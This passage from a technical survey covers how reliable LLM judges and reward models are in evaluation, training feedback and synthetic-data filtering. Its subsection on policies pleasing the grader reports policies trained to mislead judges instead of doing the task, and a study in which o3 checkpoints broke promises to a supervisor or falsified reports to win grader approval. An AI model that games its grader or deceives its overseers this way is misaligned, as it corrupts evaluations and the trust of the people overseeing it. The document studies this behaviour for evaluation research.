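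The judges then rated selections labelled as "your own selection" or as coming from "another language model", and some of these labels were false. Selections labelled as the judge's own averaged about 4.9, and those attributed to another model about 4.5, regardless of who had made them. All ten judges showed this effect. Compared with unlabelled ratings, the first label raised scores and the second lowered them.

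In the medical study, however, showing the models' names slightly reduced self-preference, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. Both results could hold if a model's name identifies the judge's own work less clearly than the words "your own" do, or if a judge shown eight names corrects for its bias. Hiding the author removes the effect of the label, but the preference for familiar writing remains. Reducing that preference requires judges from several model families.

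### When people disagree with each other

All these measures of agreement are harder to interpret when people disagree. Suppose three people rate a summary 2, 3 and 5. Researchers often treat the median, 3, as the correct rating, so a judge that answers 3 counts as right and two of the three people count as wrong. On a benchmark full of such items, the judge can appear better than people even if its ratings are no better than a fourth person's would be.

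He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, examined this problem on three software engineering benchmarks. In one, six people rated how well 400 commit messages (notes that describe a change to a program) explain the reason for the change. On the half of the messages that the raters disagreed about most, agreement as measured by Krippendorff's alpha was 0.63 between GPT-4 and the median human rating, but only 0.40 among the raters.

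This comparison is unfair because a median is steadier than any one person's rating. A fairer method, similar to the one in *PixelBench*, compares each person with the median of the others. The human figure then rises to 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead is not statistically significant.

Comparing a judge with human raters on disputed items also favors the judge, because researchers identify those items by looking for disagreement among the same raters. The raters are bound to agree poorly on these items, whereas the judge played no part in choosing them. He and colleagues tested this effect on a benchmark of code summaries by putting one person in the judge's place and letting the other two raters determine which items counted as disputed. The person beat the human baseline by 0.48 on Java and 0.39 on Python, while GPT-4-turbo beat it by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same items.

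Over all items, the best judge from each original study scored below the fairer human baseline on every criterion, though not always significantly. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did no better overall. On the readability of code, they scored 0.17 to 0.19, compared with 0.40 for a person. Their prompts were written for older models, which may have lowered their scores, but there is no evidence here that newer judges have reached the human baseline on these tasks.

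He and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for items with high, partial and low agreement among people. When a single number is needed, they propose Human-Ceiling Agreement, which is 0 for random ratings and 1 for a judge that agrees with people as well as they agree with each other. This measure gives less weight to disputed items, which make up half of the commit messages but count for only 17% of the score.

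### Correcting a score for known errors

A judge doesn't have to be perfect for its scores to be useful, provided that its error rates are known. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct outputs and 20% of incorrect ones. If 30 of a model's 100 outputs are correct, the judge accepts 27 of them and also 14 of the 70 incorrect ones, so it reports 41% instead of 30%. In general, if θ is the true share of correct outputs, the share p that the judge accepts is

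p = θ × TPR + (1 − θ) × FPR

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Here that is (0.41 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.21 / 0.70 = 0.30. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and researchers have long used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The raw score can also be too low. If 90% of the outputs are correct, this judge reports 83%. It overstates any true accuracy below two thirds and understates any above it. It also shrinks differences between models, so a 10-point improvement shows up as 7 points.

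### Uncertainty from a small labelled sample

In practice, developers have to estimate TPR and FPR by comparing the judge with human labels on a small sample. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, an ICML 2026 paper, show how much uncertainty this adds. The variance of the corrected score is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + θ² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

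Here n is the number of outputs that only the judge has graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of incorrect and correct outputs in the labelled sample. More verdicts from the judge shrink only the first term. Because of the denominator, the uncertainty grows quickly as the judge gets worse.

Suppose the judge in the example has graded 1,000 outputs, and people have labelled 100 correct and 100 incorrect ones. The usual 95% interval around the raw score runs from 38% to 44%, which misses the true value of 30%. The corrected interval runs from about 21% to 39%. Even with unlimited verdicts, it would still extend about 8 points on either side of the estimate. In simulations, the uncorrected interval almost never contained the true value, while the corrected one did about 95% of the time.

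Choosing which outputs to label can help. For this judge, the method assigns about twice as many labels to incorrect outputs as to correct ones, because uncertainty about the judge's FPR matters more. This would narrow the interval from 8.2 to about 7.5 points on either side. Lee, Zeng and colleagues also give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide in total. However, its figures imply a true accuracy of about zero, and the interval cannot extend below zero.

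Using human labels alone may be better than using the judge. Averaging human labels for 200 randomly chosen outputs would give an interval of about 6 points on either side, narrower than with the judge. According to the paper's formula, a judge that is equally accurate on correct and incorrect outputs must be right at least 85% of the time for the correction to improve on human labels alone, and at 85% it helps only if about half of the outputs are correct. At 95%, it helps whenever the share of correct outputs is between about 6% and 94%. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, a large collection of human preferences, was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on the easier AlpacaEval.

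*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to safety tests, in which a developer wants to show that a model fails less often than some limit. Suppose the limit is 25%, and the judge flags 90% of failures and 20% of good outputs as failures. A model exactly at the limit would have 0.90 × 0.25 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 37.5% of its outputs flagged. The test sets the pass mark far enough below 37.5% that an unsafe model has at most about a 5% chance of passing.

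The less precisely the developer knows the judge's error rates, the lower the pass mark has to be. With 10,000 verdicts and exactly known rates, it would be about 36.7%, which corresponds to a true failure rate of 24%. If the rates are estimated from 100 human labels, 25 of them failures, it drops to about 31%, or a true failure rate of 16%. Feng, Shen and colleagues call the loss from estimating the rates the "Oracle Gap". A model with a true failure rate of 20% is safe enough, but it would usually be rejected when the rates are estimated from those 100 labels.

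When there are very few labels, estimates of the judge's error rates may be far from the truth. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate these error rates together with the model's failure rate, and use the labels to keep the error rates within a plausible range. This introduces a small bias but makes the estimate more stable. The method reduced the mean squared error by up to 9%, and by up to 30% when they also estimated the error rates separately for different levels of the judge's confidence.

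### Reusing error rates for another model

Measuring a judge's error rates on one model and reusing them for others saves the expense of new labels. The rates still apply if a new model is right more or less often than the old one, but not if its mistakes are harder for the judge to detect.

Suppose the judge accepts 20% of model A's wrong answers but 40% of model B's, because B writes more convincingly. It accepts 90% of correct answers from both. If A is right 50% of the time and B 45%, the judge accepts 55% of A's answers and 62.5% of B's. Correcting both scores with A's error rates gives 50% for A and 61% for B, so the worse model appears to be 11 points better.

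Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind on biology questions. Mistral Large's TPR − FPR, which measures how well a judge tells correct answers from incorrect ones, was 0.09 when it graded Gemma 3 and 0.38 when it graded Qwen 2.5. On mathematics, the two values were much closer. Claude Opus 5.5's error rate on the solar-cell questions also depended on which system had written the answers. A judge's preference for answers from its own model family could have a similar effect.

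Fiedler recommends measuring TPR − FPR for each model, with confidence intervals, before relying on a shared correction. If this difference is low for any model, every corrected score should be treated with caution. A common alternative, prediction-powered inference, starts from the average human label in the small sample and adjusts it according to how the judge's verdicts differ between that sample and the full test. This method works better with weak judges but generally needs human labels for every model. It can also be biased if the share of correct outputs in the labelled sample differs from that in the full test.

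Comparisons are safer when the models being compared are likely to make similar mistakes. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) used DeepSeek to judge compressed versions of financial models, then had Claude Sonnet 5 judge 3,000 of the same responses. The two judges agreed on 91.6%. To decide which was more accurate, one author labelled all 252 responses on which they disagreed and another 252 on which they agreed, without seeing either verdict. After weighting for how common each group was, DeepSeek matched the human labels 91.4% of the time and Claude 90.0%. Using Claude for every score raised the results by 4 to 15 points, but every significant difference between versions stayed significant and in the same direction.

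## What does simulated feedback require of an evaluator?

Suppose a developer wants a model to write clearer instructions for assembling furniture. An evaluator can replace human feedback on the model's drafts in three ways. It can pick the better of two drafts, which gives the developer preferences to train on. It can score each new draft during reinforcement learning, as FARE can by verifying answers. It can also explain what is wrong with a draft so that the model can revise it.

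The harm an error does depends on the kind of feedback. A wrong preference is one bad example among thousands. A predictably wrong score does more harm, because the policy (the model in training) keeps producing whatever scores well. A false criticism can lead the model to spoil a correct draft.

### Simulated annotators

In 2023, 1,000 human comparisons cost about $300, so finding out which training method worked best was expensive. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the people with language models, which cost $6 per 1,000 comparisons. They wanted to predict which methods would do best with human preferences, not to train a good model.

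Dubois and colleagues created 13 simulated annotators by varying the model, the prompt and the examples in the prompt. As a group, the simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three people on 65% of comparisons, while another person agreed with that majority on 66%. For training, they also reversed 25% of the preferences at random.

They added these errors because people are inconsistent too, and inconsistency affects training. A reward model that learns from noisy preferences makes mistakes, and a policy that trains on it for long enough exploits them. Its reward keeps rising while people like its answers less, which researchers call over-optimisation. This happened when the preferences came from humans or the noisy annotators, but not when they came from a single, consistent GPT-4 prompt. A researcher who relied on that prompt would have wrongly concluded that it was safe to keep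 training.

The reversals do not change which output wins on average. If the annotators prefer output A 80% of the time, A still wins 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 65% of comparisons after the reversals.

Spearman's correlation between the ranking from simulated feedback and the ranking from human feedback was 0.98. That figure includes models that are easy to rank, such as GPT-4 and a model not trained to follow instructions. Among the six models that Dubois and colleagues trained themselves, the correlation was 0.94, with one neighbouring pair in the wrong order.

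The noisy annotators were the best evaluator for predicting an experiment with people, but not for training a model. Before training, people preferred the model's answers to those of a reference model 44% of the time. The figure was 43% after training on the noisy preferences, 50% after training on preferences from the single GPT-4 prompt, and 55% after training on human preferences.

More recent experiments use a strong evaluator in place of people, without the added noise. Researchers train a weaker evaluator on its verdicts, train a policy on the weaker evaluator's scores, and then use the strong evaluator to measure whether the policy has improved. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a reward model called ArmoRM as the strong evaluator. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026)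 used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Developers who only want a better model train directly on an evaluator's preferences or scores, without imitating human inconsistency.

### Correct rankings that teach slowly

An evaluator that ranks every pair of outputs correctly can still be a bad teacher. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the push towards an output depends on how likely the output is and how far its score exceeds the policy's average:

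push = probability of the output × (its score − average score)

Suppose a policy writes two outputs equally often, and one is better. One evaluator scores them 0.50 and 0.51, and another scores them 0 and 1.

| | Scores of 0.50 and 0.51 | Scores of 0 and 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ranking accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Average score | 0.505 | 0.5 |
| Push towards the better output | 0.0025 | 0.25 |
| Reward variance | 0.000025 | 0.25 |

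Reward variance is the average squared distance between an output's score and the policy's average score. With the first evaluator, the push toward the better output is 100 times weaker, so the policy takes 100 times as long to reach any given preference for it.

Razin and colleagues proved a general version of this for language models. The time a policy needs to improve by a given amount is at least proportional to

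(reward variance)^(−1/3)

where the variance is an average over the training prompts at the start of training. In the example, the variance is 10,000 times lower, so this minimum is about 22 times higher. The real slowdown can be larger, as it is here. They also proved, for a simplified policy, that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow while one that ranks almost every pair wrongly teaches quickly. The bad ranker succeeds because it gives one very good output a much higher score than everything else.

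Multiplying all the scores by 100 would solve the problem in the example, so a fair comparison of reward models requires putting them on the same scale first. A harder problem arises when an evaluator uses most of its scale on outputs the policy never produces. Suppose it scores nonsense 0 and two sensible answers 0.98 and 0.99. Training on these scores would steer a weak policy away from nonsense but would barely improve a policy that already answers sensibly. The best reward model for training one policy can therefore be a poor choice for another.

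Some algorithms reduce the problem by rescaling scores within each group of outputs. GRPO, a common one, subtracts the group average from each output's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which makes scores of 0.50 and 0.51 equivalent to 0 and 1. But this also magnifies random errors in the scores, and it cannot help when every output gets the same score. Ties are likely when a judge gives whole numbers, so Liu and colleagues used the average of the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probabilities. If a judge assigns a 60% probability to a 7 and 40% to an 8, the reward is 7.4.

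To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters using different reward models. They made one that was perfectly accurate but had a reward variance of only 0.11 by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. Another, trained on the policy's own outputs, ranked only 66% of pairs of such outputs correctly but had a variance of 0.63. Measured by ArmoRM's scores, the policy improved much more slowly with the perfectly accurate reward model than with less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the less accurate reward models also worked better than ArmoRM itself, whose variance was 0.26.

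Across six reward models, improvement after one pass correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.40 with accuracy. The negative correlation is partly due to the one reward model deliberately designed to teach slowly, which has a large effect in such a small sample. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation with improvement, at 0.94.

High variance without accuracy is not enough either. In a second experiment, the public reward model RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and its scores rose the most during training. But the answers did not improve to match, because the reward model was inaccurate. Errors also matter more with longer training, and the answers' true quality can begin to fall.

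Some evaluator errors can help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that a policy can get stuck on mediocre outputs. Suppose a policy writes a poor answer 60% of the time, a mediocre one 35% and an excellent one 5%, and their true values are 0, 0.5 and 1. The average value is 0.225, so the push towards the mediocre answer is 0.35 × (0.5 − 0.225) = 0.096, while the push towards the excellent one is only 0.05 × (1 − 0.225) = 0.039. If the evaluator wrongly gives the mediocre answer a 0, the average falls to 0.05, and the only positive push is towards the excellent answer.

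An evaluator's error on an output the policy almost never produces has little effect on training. Shang and colleagues therefore developed versions of ranking accuracy that weight errors by how much they harm training. These usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak.

### Benchmark scores and training results

These results help explain why benchmarks predict some uses of a reward model better than others. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark in which the reward model usually has to find the one correct response among four. They then had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers on seven standard tests. Benchmark scores had a 0.87 correlation with the quality of the chosen answers. This kind of selection, called best-of-N, depends only on which answer is ranked first, so a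 perfect ranker is always the best choice for it.

The results were different for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO, a widely used algorithm. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, so the benchmark could be used to rule out bad reward models but not to pick the best one.

Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse than this. The policy improved far less when its reward model came from a different model lineage or was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. A reward model of the same lineage may be better at judging the policy's outputs, though the experiment does not establish this. Malik and colleagues recommend applying a good reward model's training recipe to one's own model instead of downloading the highest-scoring reward model.

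The benchmark also tests whether differences in score reflect differences in quality. A model asked to name a colour of the rainbow could correctly answer "red" or "green". If the reward model scores "red" much higher, the policy will learn to answer "red" every time. To do well on this part, a reward model must score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers must be larger than the gaps among correct ones.

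In an earlier experiment, accuracy was more useful. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained nine versions of Llama-3.1-8B, each with a different reward model, and collected 12,190 votes from people comparing the results. Accuracy on human preferences best predicted those votes. But they used DPO, a method that learns from which response won but not by how much, so reward variance could have little effect.

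A reward model's accuracy in its weakest subjects predicted the votes better than its average accuracy did. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any subject. Training with four of the nine reward models did not raise Llama's rating.

### Policies that learn to please the grader

An evaluator that agrees with a trusted judge can still be exploited. Liu and colleagues trained small judges to reproduce the scores of gpt-oss-120b, then used the small judges to train policies. The table shows each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, and how gpt-oss-120b's scores for the policies changed during training.

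| Judge | Agreement | Policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.90 | rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning it developed itself | 0.86 | rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning learned from gpt-oss-120b | 0.86 | kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned from gpt-oss-120b | 0.89 | kept rising |

The 14B judge with rubrics agreed most closely with gpt-oss-120b, but policies still learned to exploit it. Larger judges only delayed the exploitation, and a penalty for moving too far from the original policy did not prevent it.

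Despite the apparent success in the last two rows, the outputs show that the strongest policy had learned to get high scores by writing text that misleads judges instead of doing the task. Liu and colleagues rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions several times to warn it about the trick, but it still gave high scores. The policy also misled GPT-4.1, which preferred this eight-billion-parameter model to Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark.

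The small judges learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, so they may have picked up its blind spots, and GPT-4.1 seems to share some of them. As in Zhou's experiments, a second judge is a weak check on a policy trained by another judge, so someone needs to read a sample of the outputs.

A policy can also learn to pursue the grader's approval as a general strategy, which *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that aims to do what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so a better score cannot distinguish the two.

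To separate them, the researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what a model believed about its grader:

1. They trained one copy of the model on invented documents, such as memos and articles, which said that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty.
2. They trained a second copy on documents that said the reverse.
3. They gave both copies a programming task in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and cannot finish without it.

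A model that follows its developers should break the promise more often in the second copy, while one that follows the grader should break it more often in the first. The documents describe both parties' wishes because, if they described only the grader's, a model that follows its developers might infer that they wanted the same thing.

Tests of the method used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in reinforcement learning, before any safety training. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents said the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% of the time when they said it rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

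Højmark and colleagues also tested models on harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 tests, the preference for the grader's style grew during training, while preferences between other parties changed much less. The growth was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. A version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on programming tests was also more sensitive to the grader. On one style choice, it shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

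The method does not always identify whom a model is trying to please. When the researchers trained a model to please users, it still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. The o3 versions also lacked the safety training that a released model receives. But training against bad behaviour may not remove reward-seeking, since the model could learn what the grader checks during that training. It might then behave differently when it expects no grader, or a grader with other preferences.

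### Criticism that makes answers worse

Written criticism carries more information than a score, but the model has to act on it. Kumar and colleagues tested what happens when the critic lacks the material it needs. Two open models answered requests that included requirements a program can check, such as a word limit. Gemini 2.5 Flash criticised the answers, the models revised them, and the program counted how many requirements the revisions met. The researchers ran similar tests on factual questions and school arithmetic.

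| Feedback | Requirements met | Factual answers correct | Arithmetic answers correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Judge without the material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| No criticism, only told to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Judge with the material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Correct report of what failed | 90% | 81% | 91% |

In the first test, the judge without the material saw the answer but not the request. With its criticism, the models fixed 90 requirements but broke 331 they had already met. When simply told to revise, they fixed 98 and broke 56. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of the 331, and the other 146 were side effects of changes made elsewhere. On a subset of the answers, the share of requirements met fell in each of three rounds, from 85% to 73%, 71% and 68%.

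In practice, a judge is usually given at least part of the request. It might get what the user asked but not the formatting rules in the developer's instructions. In a later test of that situation, the share of requirements met still fell by 8 points.

Even when shown everything, the judge complained about roughly half of the requirements that the answers in the subset already met, and its feedback did no better than an instruction to revise. Acting on only the worst complaint from the uninformed judge reduced the harm by about 60%. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the share of complaints that are correct matters more than the number of faults the judge finds. They reached this explanation after an earlier prediction failed, and it partly holds by construction, since a perfect report contains no complaints about correct answers.

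The arithmetic results show why an experiment needs a group that is only told to revise. Without any criticism to work from, the model made 69 of 265 correct solutions wrong, perhaps because the request implied a mistake. Even the uninformed judge looks helpful by comparison, although its feedback left the results slightly worse than no revision. The choice of judge matters too. As a judge with access to the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 improved the results on all three tests.

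### Testing an evaluator for each use

A developer should test an evaluator on outputs from the policy it will teach. In an experiment by Razin and colleagues, a reward model trained on none of the policy's outputs ranked 76% of pairs from a standard dataset correctly, but only 59% of pairs from the policy. A reward model trained entirely on the policy's outputs ranked 63% of the dataset pairs and 66% of the policy pairs correctly.

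| Use | What the evaluator needs | How to test it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preferences for training | correct choices in every subject the training covers | accuracy in the weakest subject, on pairs the policy wrote |
| Scores during reinforcement learning | correct rankings, clear gaps between good and bad outputs, small gaps between equally good ones, and few errors a policy can exploit | accuracy and reward variance on the policy's outputs, then a short training run whose results people or known answers check |
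| Criticism for revision | everything the output had to respect, and few false complaints | the share of complaints that are correct, and a comparison with leaving the output alone and with only asking for a revision |

Scoring also has to be fast, since the evaluator must grade every output the policy generates. Liu and colleagues found that training with a judge that compares pairs of answers took about six times as long as training with one that rates single answers.

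The tests for reinforcement learning need repeating during training, because a reward model that separates the policy's early outputs well may give nearly equal scores to its later ones. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the policies' scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then jumped as the policies learned the deceptive strategy, so a check early in training would have missed it.

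## What does synthetic data generation require of an evaluator?

Suppose a developer wants a model that answers questions about bicycle repair, but has only a few hundred real examples. A larger model can write 100,000 more questions and answers. An evaluator scores them, a program discards or repairs those with low scores, and the developer trains the new model on what remains. Developers also use this process to make test questions and to make training data for evaluators such as FARE.

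The evaluator usually has no reference answers, because the questions are new. A developer who had a trusted answer to every question could simply train on those answers.

The two kinds of mistake also have different consequences. The generator can replace a good example that the evaluator discards, but the new model learns from any bad example the evaluator accepts. Accepted errors do the most damage when they have something in common. A few random mistakes about bolt sizes may do little harm, but if the evaluator accepts every answer that confuses two types of brake, the new model will probably confuse them too.

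### How much a filter improves the data

The table shows how a filter that keeps 90% of good examples and 20% of bad ones changes two pools of 1,000 examples.

| | Half the pool is good | A tenth of the pool is good |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good examples kept | 450 of 500 | 90 of 100 |
| Bad examples kept | 100 of 500 | 180 of 900 |
| Share of kept examples that are good | 82% | 33% |

In general,

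good-to-bad ratio after filtering = ratio before × (true positive rate / false positive rate)

This filter multiplies the ratio by 0.90/0.20 = 4.5, so 1:1 becomes 4.5:1, but 1:9 becomes only 1:2.

With the poorer pool, keeping every good example would raise the good share only from 33% to 36%. Halving the share of bad examples kept, from 20% to 10%, would raise it to 50%. A strict filter that kept 45% of good examples and 2% of bad ones would raise it to 71%. That filter has a balanced accuracy of only 71.5%, compared with 85% for the original, so balanced accuracy is a poor way to choose a filter. However, with the strict filter the generator must produce twice as many examples for each good one kept.

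### Checking and repairing without a reference

The evaluator can still check an example against the instructions that produced it. Davidson, Seguin and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation*, describe a system called Simula that keeps these instructions for every example:

1. A model lists the ways in which the data should vary. For stories about cats, these might be the type of cat, the format and the audience. It then divides each into finer categories.
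2. The system samples a combination, such as a house cat, a poem and a travel enthusiast, and the model turns it into a request for a haiku about a house cat's adventure.
3. The model writes the haiku.
4. A critic checks that it is a haiku, that the cat is a house cat and that it has an adventure.
5. If the haiku fails, the system either discards it or has the model revise it and repeats the check.

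For questions with a correct answer, Simula prompts the critic separately to judge whether the answer is correct and whether it is incorrect. A critic that tends to agree with any suggestion will answer yes to both, and the contradiction reveals this bias.

Repairing rejected examples saves some of them, but it also gives bad ones more chances to pass. If the critic accepts 20% of bad examples at each check, its verdicts are independent, and the revisions fix nothing, it will accept 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of them within three checks. False complaints can also spoil good examples, as they did in the revision experiments with simulated feedback.

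### A filter checked by people

*PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026) generated paired customer-service conversations for testing evaluators and measured how well its filters worked. For each task and criterion, such as friendliness, a model writes instructions that steer an agent towards good, acceptable or bad behaviour. The agent does the task twice, at different levels, and the conversation intended to be better is labelled "better". Two judges then compare the conversations in turn, and either can reject the pair by disagreeing with the label.

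Three people compared each of 150 pairs. In the table, a pair is valid if the majority agreed with its label. I calculated the counts from the published percentages.

| Stage | Valid pairs | Invalid pairs | Share valid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before filtering | 110 | 40 | 73.3% |
| After the first judge | 96 | 18 | 84.2% |
| After both judges | 88 | 16 | 84.6% |

The first judge rejected 22 invalid pairs and 14 valid ones, which is a reasonable tradeoff. The second judge rejected ten more pairs, of which only two were invalid. Together, the judges kept 80% of the valid pairs and 40% of the invalid ones, which doubled the ratio of valid to invalid pairs. At the same rates, a pool that started 10% valid would end up only 18% valid.

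When the judges rejected a pair, the program retried the task up to twice. This raised the number of accepted pairs from 770 to 1,000, at a total cost of $23.63. But people checked only first attempts. Later attempts came from tasks that had already failed, so a smaller share of them was probably valid before filtering. If half were valid, 67% of those that passed the same filter would be valid.

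The remaining errors limit what the finished test can measure. If about 15% of the labels are wrong, an evaluator that always agreed with people would score about 85%. Claude Opus 5, the best of the 25 evaluators tested, scored 85.1%, so the test may not show whether another evaluator is better.

### Requiring several judges to agree

If only one-tenth of a pool is good, and three judges as good as the filter above must all accept an example for it to be kept, then 91% of the kept examples will be good if the judges' errors are independent. If the judges always make the same errors, the figure will be 33%, the same as with one judge. Results from real panels fall somewhere between these two figures.

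In *Learning What to Fail On*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used panels to build training data for a small classifier. Given two sentences, the classifier decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. A larger model wrote new second sentences to fit a chosen label, and the program kept only those that the classifier got wrong, since it could learn the most from them.

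Keeping only the examples that a classifier fails on makes a strict filter necessary, because the classifier also appears to fail when it is right and the label is wrong. Suppose 900 of 1,000 new examples have the right label and the classifier is 88% accurate. It will disagree with the labels of about 108 correctly labelled examples and at least 88 of the 100 mislabelled ones. The share of correct labels therefore falls from 90% in the original pool to at most 55% among the examples kept.

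Kazoom and colleagues then kept only the examples whose label every judge on the panel agreed with. The table shows how many remained and how accurate the retrained classifier was on SNLI, a standard dataset for this task. The larger judges had 14 to 32 billion parameters, and the smaller ones had fewer than 3 billion.

| Judges | Examples kept, larger judges | Accuracy | Examples kept, small judges | Accuracy |
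| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 16,147 | 91.02% | 17,982 | 89.74% |
| Two | 9,312 | 91.49% | 11,436 | 90.21% |
| Three | 6,438 | 92.13% | 7,905 | 90.96% |

Using more judges left less data and produced a better classifier. But Kazoom and colleagues report 91.55% in what appears to be the same setup without judges, and only the panel of three larger judges beat that, by about half a point. It is also unclear from the description whether the judges filtered the test examples too, which would have made the test easier for the larger panels.

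### A small judge for a billion examples

Some pipelines need so many verdicts that using a large judge is impractical. At one second per verdict, judging a billion examples would take a single machine about 32 years.

Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026), in *FineInstructions*, turned web documents into more than a billion questions and answers. They made about 18 million templates from questions people had asked, and trained small models to match templates to documents and fill in the templates. One template was a question about the effects of a medical condition, and a forum post about diabetes supplied both the condition and the answer. They required at least 80% of each answer to be copied from the document.

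A 3.8-billion-parameter judge scored each pair from 1 to 5, and the program kept those that scored 4 or 5. The rubric mainly concerns whether the answer addresses the question, so a relevant answer copied from a mistaken post could easily pass.

The researchers trained models from scratch on the same amount of text, with and without this filter. MixEval has reference answers, while MT-Bench-101 uses a model to grade open-ended responses out of 10.

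| Training text | Filter | MixEval | MixEval, hard questions | MT-Bench-101 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 23 billion tokens | no | 30.1% | 20.2% | 2.6 |
| 23 billion tokens | yes | 31.7% | 19.2% | 2.8 |
| 300 billion tokens | no | 33.3% | 21.8% | 3.6 |
| 300 billion tokens | yes | 33.0% | 21.8% | 3.9 |

When GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' responses directly, the model trained on filtered data won 61.4% of the time with the larger corpus but only 46.5% with the smaller one, so the filter's benefit is uncertain. Converting the documents mattered far more. A model trained on the larger corpus's original documents scored 24.0% on MixEval, about nine points lower than the models trained on either converted version. The filter may have had little to remove because the answers were already mostly human writing.

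### Good examples that teach little

An evaluator that selects training examples should consider whether the model can learn from them, as well as whether they are good. Even a perfect answer to "How do I pump up a tyre?" teaches nothing to a model that already knows how.

In *PiKa*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025) compared selecting the best existing examples with writing harder ones. They had GPT-4o write 30,000 expert-level requests and several answers to each, and a reward model chose the best answer. They used the same reward model to select the top 30,000 examples from Magpie-Pro, an existing synthetic dataset. They then trained Llama-3-8B on each set and compared its responses with GPT-4 Turbo's, adjusting for length. The model trained on the new examples won 32.8% of comparisons, while the one trained on the Magpie-Pro selection won 20.9%. Training on all 300,000 Magpie-Pro examples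 raised the latter figure to only 24.1%.

GPT-4o rated the average difficulty of PiKa's requests at 7.4 out of 10, compared with 3.0 for the selected Magpie-Pro requests. To test whether difficulty was the cause, Yin and colleagues rewrote 10,000 PiKa requests to be easier while keeping their topics. The win rate fell from 31.0% to 24.4%, and to 21.9% for an even easier version. Replacing the reward model with an older one changed the win rate by about one percentage point, roughly as much as drawing a different sample of requests.

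The results from Kazoom and colleagues support the same conclusion. Removing the judges from their full system lowered accuracy on SNLI by 0.9 points, while removing the requirement that the classifier get the example wrong lowered it by about 3.5 points.

The usefulness of a synthetic example also changes as a model learns. *Let Training Guide Selection* (Wu, Lakdawala et al., 2026) introduced FROST, which scores synthetic examples during training by whether they push the model in the same direction as real data. It compares gradients, which are lists of how fast the model's error changes with each parameter. For example, if a model with two parameters has a recent gradient of (2, −1) on real data, a synthetic example with the gradient (1, −1) scores 2 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 3, so learning from it should also reduce the error on real data. An example with the gradient (−1, 1) scores −3 and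 should increase that error.

These scores are noisy, so FROST first averages them over a batch. If the average is moderate compared with recent batches, FROST keeps the whole batch. Otherwise, it removes individual examples whose scores are too low or unusually high.

Wu and colleagues tested FROST on classifying images, turning questions into database queries, and predicting which adverts lead to purchases or sign-ups. FROST discarded 20% to 36% of the synthetic data, and random selection discarded a similar share. Every version kept all the real data.

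| Training data | Image accuracy | Query accuracy | Change in advert prediction error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real data only | 76.0% | 57.1% | 0 |
| With all synthetic data | 79.5% | 64.8% | +0.211% |
| With a random selection | 79.3% | 64.1% | +0.118% |
| With FROST's selection | 80.6% | 65.7% | −0.096% |

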